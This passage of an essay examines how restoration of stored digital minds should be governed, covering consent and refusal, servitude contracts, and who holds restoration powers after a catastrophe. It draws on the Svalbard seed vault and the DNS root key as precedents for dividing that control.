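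But survivors will seldom need to override a refusal. If 68% of people refuse and ten stored engineers have some essential skill, the chance that all ten refuse is about 2%. Survivors can restore an engineer who did not refuse, or restore a teacher and train someone new.

Organ donation is a useful comparison for the few cases that remain. In most countries, doctors may not take a dead person's kidneys if that person refused, even if the kidneys could save two lives. Ada's refusal should count for at least as much, because she would have to live through her restoration and the work that followed, while a dead donor feels nothing. Her case also differs from conscription, because conscripts live in the society they defend and she has asked for nothing from the survivors.

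It would be hard to insist on honoring a refusal to be restored if a billion people could return only with the refuser's help. Survivors might be justified in waking her once to explain the situation and ask for help, but they would not be justified in forcing her to work. Custodians could avoid some of these conflicts by asking about such emergencies in the directive form. Many people who do not want a second life might agree to two years of emergency work, followed by a free choice about whether to continue.

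### Restoration into servitude

Someone who consented to restoration may still wake into a life she never agreed to. A custodian might restore poor people only if they had signed a promise to work off the cost. Many migrants to colonial America similarly agreed to work for several years in return for their passage. But a migrant could ask about conditions before sailing, while a dormant person wakes with the contract already in force. John Stuart Mill argued that people cannot use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery. By the same reasoning, courts should enforce the restored person's debt only in money, if at all, and should ignore any clause that gives up her right to quit.

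Giving a restored person the right to stop does not fully make up for restoring them against their will. If Ada refused restoration and is restored anyway, she has to end her own life to carry out a decision she had already made, perhaps while afraid of dying and with strangers begging her to stay. Stopping also does not undo any suffering she has already gone through.

Courts have struggled to count this as an injury. Edward Winter, an 82-year-old patient in Ohio, had asked his doctor not to let anyone resuscitate him, but in 1988 a nurse restarted his heart. He had a stroke two days later and lived for almost two more years, partly paralysed. In 1996 the state's supreme court refused to award damages for prolonging his life. If courts treated Ada the same way, custodians would risk little by ignoring her directive.

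The right to stop running does little to protect a digital mind if it covers only the running copy, because a captor could start the same file again. The mind also needs a right to have every copy deleted, or sealed so that no custodian will open it. Even that right could not protect the mind from a thief who already had an unencrypted copy.

Someone who wanted restoration may still find the new world unbearable. Her despair may pass, so a custodian could reasonably offer to pause her before deleting her, with a new directive about when to wake her. If she had refused restoration, though, making her wait would only prolong the wrong done by restoring her.

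The hardest case is a person who is restored with damage. Sandberg warned, in comments reported by Live Science, that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations whom people would have a duty to look after, and that it might be unethical to switch them off. Suppose Ada wrote, "If I wake too damaged to understand this, stop me." The woman who wakes might be content and resist being stopped, like the patient in The Hague. Dworkin and Dresser would disagree about her as they did about Margo. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia*, a study of 14 Dutch cases, found that the people deciding weighed the patient's past wishes together with present expressions and visible suffering, and that agreement among those involved was important. *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* suggests putting a mind with serious problems into a "sleep-mode" so that it does not suffer. Ada's custodian could pause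 the damaged woman until engineers can repair her, an option the Dutch doctor did not have.

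## Who decides on restoration after mass destruction

Custodians can learn from Ada's directive what she wants, but not whether her city has really been destroyed or whether she or somebody else should get the only available machine. After a catastrophe, somebody has to settle such questions for a whole population that cannot object, and those decisions will shape the restored society.

### Four powers

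Restoring a population involves four separate powers. Somebody has to declare that the running copies are lost, choose which backup of each person to start, decide the order in which people wake, and set the conditions they wake to, such as how fast they run and what they learn about the time they lost.

Suppose Ada's city has a seven-member council made up of the mayor, two allies and four opponents. Two of the opponents, Ada and Ben, turned against him in May, when they found out that he had been taking bribes. In June an attack destroys the city's machines. Only the mayor, who was running at a remote site, survives. Any one of the four powers would let him take control of the council.

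| Power | What the mayor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the loss | He never declares it | He governs alone |
| Choosing the version | He restores Ada and Ben from April, saying that the attackers altered later backups | He has five votes out of seven |
| Setting the order | He wakes his allies now and his opponents in a year | For a year he wins every vote 3–0 |
| Setting the conditions | He runs his opponents at a hundredth of normal speed | A vote that stays open for a day gives them 14 minutes |

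The mayor could also declare a loss that never happened. If his opponents had merely lost their connection, he could start their April copies and give those copies the council seats.

Someone who restores older backups may claim that the newer ones were tampered with. That might be true, since an attacker can edit a mind shortly before the custodian backs it up. A sensible default is to start the newest backup that passes the integrity checks. Anyone who wants to use an older one should have to publish the evidence, persuade people who gain nothing from the choice, and keep the newer file so that a court can examine it later.

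### Who could hold the powers

| Candidate | Legitimacy | Speed | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodians | Weak, since people hired them only to store files | Fast, since they have the files | Low, since a buyer or an invader can take over a company |
| Kin | Strong for one person, none for a population | Slow, and many kin will be dormant too | Mixed, since some would inherit if nobody restored their relative |
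| Surviving government | Strong if voters chose it, but most of them may be dormant | Fairly fast | Low, since its leaders gain from choosing who returns |
| Surviving minds, by vote | Weak if few survive | Slow | Low, since every person they restore dilutes their own votes |
| Automatic rules | Strong if the population approved them beforehand | Fastest | Hard to bribe, but open to hacking and false signals |

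No candidate does well on all three counts, so it makes sense to divide the powers. People outside the stricken region, who gain nothing from the outcome, could declare the loss. Each person's directive could determine which version is restored, with the default rule applying to anyone who left none. The population could vote on the order of restoration in advance, while it is still running. A law could set minimum conditions for waking, such as running at normal speed and having access to more than one account of the lost interval. The government would keep its other duties in the recovery, but this division would prevent it from choosing its own voters.

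### A vault that returns seeds only to their owners

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008 inside an Arctic mountain, is the best working example of a custodian with little power over what it stores. It stores duplicate seeds from genebanks, which preserve crop varieties. According to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026), it holds more than 1.4 million samples from over 130 genebanks.

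Under the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* (2021), depositing seeds transfers no property rights. The boxes normally stay sealed, and the ministry may hand them only to the depositor, its successor in title, or someone the depositor names. A genebank can withdraw its seeds at any time by written notice, and the ministry has a year to return them.

ICARDA, a research centre for dry-land farming with headquarters near Aleppo in Syria, made the first withdrawal. Between 2008 and 2014 it sent 116,484 samples to Svalbard. Fighting escalated in 2012, and by 2015 the Aleppo genebank could no longer operate. That September, ICARDA asked for 38,073 samples back. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* (2017) reports that ICARDA staff sowed them in November and harvested new seed from many of them the following year. ICARDA made further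 withdrawals in 2017 and 2019. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019) adds that the centre had by then deposited fresh seeds of 42,729 varieties and other samples in the vault.

Norway never had to judge whether the Aleppo collection was lost, or which seeds mattered most, because ICARDA's staff had escaped and could decide. After a mass catastrophe, the depositors of digital minds would themselves be in storage and unable to decide. The contract's rule about successors would not solve this, because whoever inherited Ada's property would control Ada. The contract also lets the ministry end a deposit on a year's notice if Norwegian policy changes, and that notice would be little use to a dormant person. If the ministry's negligence damages the seeds, it owes only the cost of packing and shipping new ones.

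Vaults for minds could adopt the sealed boxes and the ban on transfers, but each person would need a trustee with no claim on their property. The vaults would also need outside supervision. Norway, for example, reports on the seed vault every two years to the governing body of an international treaty on crop diversity, according to FAO, the UN's food agency.

### Seven shares of the internet's key

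A second precedent comes from the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into the addresses of computers. Computers use digital signatures to check that nobody has tampered with a translation, and these signatures all depend on one key at the top of the system, in the root zone. ICANN, the non-profit organization in charge, keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia.

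IANA, which handles ICANN's work on the root zone, explains who can use the root zone's signing key in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022). Each site has seven outside officers, and at least three must take part whenever staff sign with the key. Staff hold the combinations to the safes, so neither group can sign alone, and a separate organization prepares what they sign. Backups of the key are encrypted with a second key, which is split into seven shares. Any five shares can rebuild the second key. The seven shareholders must prove every year that they still have their shares, but no contract obliges them to come in an emergency.

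IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists one shareholder each from New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago, and two from the United States. Nobody affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI or Verisign may serve. A government that seized every share in its own country would get two at most.

Two incidents in 2020 tested the arrangement. On 11 February, the day before a signing ceremony in California, staff could not open one of the safes. The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock. The Virginia site was available as a fallback, and nothing on the internet stopped working because staff sign several months in advance.

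Then the pandemic kept the officers at home. Without a ceremony, signature checks would have started to fail in July, according to Domain Incite (2020). According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), four officers sent staff the keys to their safe deposit boxes, and staff acted in their place. ICANN also planned to produce nine months of signatures at once instead of three.

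This was probably the right decision, but it gave staff enough keys to sign without any officer present. Keyholders for a population of stored minds would face the same pressure in a worse emergency. They could prepare by authorizing in advance only the small volunteer crew described earlier, in case they cannot meet for a year.

### Governments that plan for their own loss

Governments have planned for the loss of their leaders since the early Cold War, and some of their rules divide decision-making power well. American law lists 18 officials who would succeed the president, in a fixed order, and one of them stays away when the others gather for the president's annual address to Congress. The vice president, who gains most if a living president is declared unable to serve, needs a majority of the cabinet to make that declaration. If the president disputes it, Congress decides.

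Rules for replacing a legislature are weaker. In 2005 the US House of Representatives adopted a rule that allows a smaller quorum if a catastrophe leaves many members missing. A few dozen survivors could pass bills for the whole country, much as the mayor and his allies could decide for Ada's city.

Nuclear forces have rules for acting when they lose contact with their leaders. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, who open them only if the government appears to have been destroyed. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of their checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes Perimeter, a Soviet system that let a small crew in a bunker launch missiles only if the leadership had switched the system on, sensors had detected nuclear explosions, and contact with the leadership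 had ceased. The crew still made the final decision. A restoration system could likewise require advance permission and physical evidence of destruction, as well as loss of contact.

### Four designs and how they fail

Suppose a vault copies the root zone's five-of-seven rule, and each keyholder independently has an even chance of surviving a global war. The chance that at least five survive is only 23%. Requiring three instead would raise the chance to 77%, but three keyholders are also easier to corrupt. If someone had a 10% chance of fooling or bribing each keyholder, again independently, the chance of corrupting at least five would be about one in 5,700, compared with one in 39 for at least three.

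A threshold that falls over time is better than a fixed one. Five of the seven keyholders could act at once, while three would have to announce their plan and wait a year, during which any of the other four could stop them by objecting. An attacker with three keys would have to silence all four for that year, which is much harder than forging one message.

A trigger that acts when no signal arrives also needs care. Suppose every digital person sends the custodian a signed message once a month, and a living person misses 2% of them at random. The chance of missing three in a row is eight in a million. If the custodian treated three missed messages as death, it would wrongly declare about 8,000 people lost in any three months in a population of a billion. Silence from a whole city is better evidence, though a broken cable can cause that too. The custodian should send someone to check before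 restoring anyone.

The table gives one example of a false alarm and one of a failure to act for each of these designs and for two ways of ordering the queue.

| Design | False alarm | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| Keyholders in several countries | A forged broadcast convinces five of them that a city is gone, and they wake second copies of living people | Four die in the war, and the other three cannot open anything |
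| Trigger on silence | A solar storm cuts off a city that is still running | A thief with stolen signing keys keeps sending messages for people who are dead |
| Published order | A false report of a failing dam moves a thousand people to the front of the queue | The next person's file is damaged, and the rules do not allow skipping anyone |
| Lottery | A false report of cheating makes officials throw out an honest draw | The winners include nobody who can repair the power supply |

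The last failure is quite likely. If one person in a thousand can repair a power grid and the lottery picks a thousand people, there is a 37% chance that none of them can. Officials with the power to void a draw could keep voiding results until their friends win. To avoid this, the seven keyholders could each choose a secret number and publish its hash, then reveal the numbers and use their sum to determine the draw. One honest keyholder is enough to make the sum unpredictable, provided nobody can withhold a number after seeing the others.

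### Who wakes first

In the earlier example, custodians could run 10,000 people at first, capacity doubled every year, and restoring a billion took about 17 years. The order of restoration determines who stays dormant for most of that time.

The argument for restoring skilled people first is that they shorten everyone's wait. If engineers cut the doubling time from twelve months to ten, the last person would wake almost three years earlier, so even the people restored last should want the engineers restored first. But this argument justifies priority only for as many people as the work needs, and a government could easily describe its supporters as essential.

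Hospitals treat the patients in greatest need first because those patients are in pain or about to die. Dormant people with safe backups are neither. If a backup is decaying, the custodian can copy it, which takes far fewer resources than running the person. But some dormant people lose a great deal by waiting because someone close to them is still alive and aging. If a mother died and her six-year-old daughter survived, the mother would wake after the average wait of 15 years to find her daughter aged 21.

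Restoring people in order of death, earliest first, would be hard for officials to manipulate once the dates are on record. It would also keep a promise to people who died before the catastrophe and were already waiting to be restored. But it could not rank people who died in the same hour, and the first people restored would know the least about the current world.

A lottery treats people with equal claims equally and removes the incentive to bribe officials. It should draw whole households, because if spouses had separate tickets, only about a third of couples would be restored in the same year. The fairest system would probably reserve a small, capped share of places for people with listed skills and another for parents of surviving children, then fill the rest by household lottery.

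The people restored first would make the first laws. If the running population doubles every year, restoring half of all people takes almost 16 years, so the first 10,000 could pass laws that bind a majority who had never been able to vote on them. Emergency laws should therefore expire every year unless voters renew them. With yearly doubling, newcomers would have half the votes at each renewal.

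### Rulers who reset and founders who return

A ruler may be able to use restoration to stay in power even without a catastrophe. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky describes a scenario he calls disturbing, in which a government of digital people turns authoritarian and reprograms the virtual world they live in. Whenever someone else is about to take power, or a new religion is about to become dominant, the software blocks the change or resets the whole community, including its people, to an earlier state. Outsiders could still hack or destroy the server, but after centuries of space settlement, anyone who wanted to might be light-years away.

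A ruler who controlled restoration could use emergency powers as an excuse to reset the population. If an opposition movement needed ten years to win a majority, the ruler could keep it from ever winning one by staging a disaster every five years and restoring everyone from the same backup. People would notice that the calendar had jumped, but they would have only the ruler's explanation. Foreign keyholders and a record of events stored abroad would make this much harder.

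Founders could keep their power more quietly if, as Forethought describes, an institution consulted their stored minds on hard decisions. The Bible's authors left too little writing for us to know what they would have thought of modern technology, but a stored founder could answer questions about it. Consulting the same minds forever would also remove the need for succession, which the economist Bryan Caplan considers by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist China and the Soviet Union. However, in an analysis by Sandberg that Forethought also cites, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing, which suggests that most lose power for other reasons.

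Founders who never change would also preserve their mistakes. If Americans in 1860 could have restored the men who wrote their constitution and asked them about slavery, many of those men would have been slaveholders.

One counterargument is that the same methods could protect people. Karnofsky suggests they could ensure that no dictator ever gains power or that certain human rights always hold. Forethought argues that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent, and favours institutions that resist all changes except those from approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. It also acknowledges that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems.

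A country could protect rights without resetting its citizens by storing a panel of judges and restoring them only when a government tried to repeal one of a short list of rights, such as the right to stop running or to return from one's newest backup. The judges could block the repeal but not make laws, and a large enough majority could overrule them after a few years. If the judges were wrong, the country would have to wait for a law it wanted. A mistaken reset would do more harm, because it would erase years of everyone's life, including the memories they would need to object to it.
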